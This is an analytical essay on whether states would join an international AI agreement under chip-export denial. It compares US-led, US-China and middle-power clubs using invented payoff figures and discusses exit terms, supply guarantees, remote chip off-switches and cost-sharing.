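A state's alternative to joining an AI agreement depends on which states are members. Suppose full access to the best chips and models is worth 100 to a state, and the agreement's obligations would reduce that value by 30, so joining is worth 70. These figures and those in the table are invented, and they leave out any value the state places on slowing AI down.

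| Members | Value of joining | Value of staying out | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and allies, while Huawei is short of chips | 70 | 50 | Join |
| United States and allies, once Huawei can export many chips | 70 | 80 | Stay out |
| United States and China | 70 | 30 | Join |
| Middle powers only | 70 | 100 | Stay out |

If the same state lost only 5 under ordinary supply terms, it would keep 95, and so would accept them even after Huawei began exporting in volume. We therefore can't infer from a long record of buyers giving up Huawei equipment whether they would also join an agreement.

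**A US-led club without China.** A state that refused to join would still have its installed chips, perhaps a few thousand more from Huawei, and any Chinese model it could download. That might be enough for a government with modest needs. Strict limits on members would also make staying out more attractive over time. If members stopped training larger models while Chinese developers continued, free Chinese models would eventually overtake the members' own, even if Huawei never exported another chip. A club without China could therefore probably impose only light obligations, such as safety tests before release.

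China might also start a competing club with easier rules. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that China aims to build alternative institutions for AI governance.

If the United States and China both belonged to the agreement, a state that stayed out would lose both suppliers at once and could no longer threaten to buy from one if the other refused. Downloaded models would reduce the loss. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that developers had trained above the draft's limit by mid-2025, and they accept that members could not stop people from using the ones with published parameters. Such a model normally falls behind within months, but if nobody may train a better one, it stays close to the best available for as long as the ban holds. The pressure to join would still build up over several years, because the state's chips would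 wear out and it could not easily replace them.

This club would be the best at recruiting other states but the hardest to form. The United States would have to resume selling chips to China and give up its lead in AI. China would have to accept monitoring of its chip factories while restrictions on chip research made it harder to catch up. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that competition between the two countries has already impeded an international framework for AI safety. Export controls are part of that competition, so denial may give an American-led club more power over outsiders while making a joint club with China less likely.

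Middle powers such as Canada, the EU, Japan and Singapore could agree on limits without the United States or China. Nvidia and Huawei would still sell to outsiders, so a state would lose nothing by staying out. In the example, it would join only if it valued the limits at more than 30. That is a lot to expect when the two leaders would remain free to continue developing AI. Members might still gain by pooling computing power or bargaining jointly with suppliers.

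Such a club would have something to withhold if it included Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, since Nvidia's chips depend on all three. In theory these countries could demand limits from the United States itself, but they rely on American technology and, in most cases, American protection, so Washington could retaliate severely. They would probably try it only if the American government was already partly persuaded.

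### What might make denial recruit

In the earlier cases of technology denial, states made commitments only when complying gave them access to supply. An AI agreement with open entry would offer that access through a published test that any state could pass. The lack of such a test seems to have been part of the problem with the AI Diffusion Rule. The Atlantic Council reports that the UAE, India and Singapore objected to the idea that the United States had to keep them at least a generation behind. That objection would largely disappear if they could buy the same chips as Japan by passing the same inspection.

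If entry is open, a state could join, fill its data centres with chips and leave. Under MIRI's plan, a departing member would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters. Members would also need American and Chinese consent to sell one another chipmaking equipment, because a factory can supply chips for many years. These rules protect the agreement, but harsh exit terms may deter a cautious government from signing.

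Members would also want a guarantee of supply, which a presumption of approval does not quite give them. In MIRI's draft, a technical body has to approve every transfer of chips, and either the United States or China can veto its decisions. A member in a dispute with one of them could have its order delayed. Even an approved buyer may wait a long time during a shortage, so a guarantee would need to promise a number of chips by a certain date. The American agreement with Qatar comes fairly close, although it only authorises the sales.

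Clayton and colleagues' model of coercion implies that states would trust a guarantee more if the supplier gave up some of its discretion. O'Keefe proposes procedures to "check the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". A week before exporters had to comply with the diffusion rule, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the Trump administration had apparently not finally decided whether to repeal it. Under MIRI's draft, the United States could not make such a change alone, because new policies need the council's consensus. Smaller members would still have no vote unless the council admitted them.

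Some methods of enforcing limits would give the supplier more discretion. Belfield's plan could include chips that slow down or stop unless they regularly receive a signed certificate, and MIRI's draft allows the council to disable chips remotely if it cannot verify compliance. An off-switch would make the threat of denial much stronger, because a state that lost its supplier could also lose the use of its installed chips the same day. But it would also make Huawei's chips more attractive to any government that distrusted whoever controlled the switch. Requiring several members to agree before anyone could use the switch, a form of the "multiparty control" Belfield mentions, would reduce that distrust.

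Poorer states would probably need payment as well, as they did before joining the ozone treaty. In much of Africa, the right to buy chips is of little use without the money and electricity to run them. O'Keefe wants the countries that gain most from AI to pay, and MIRI wants wealthier members to share the costs of poorer ones. O'Keefe worries that a state could leave the agreement "but still walk away with shared assets" such as chips or model parameters. Members could avoid this by providing access to models on their own servers instead, but the recipient would then be as exposed to a cut-off as Anthropic's foreign customers were in June 2026.

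MIRI's proposed ban on importing AI services from non-members resembles the threat to Korean electronics exports that seems to have worked in the ozone case. The ban would worry the UAE and Malaysia, which want to sell computing power to foreign customers. A country that uses AI but doesn't sell it abroad would have little to lose.
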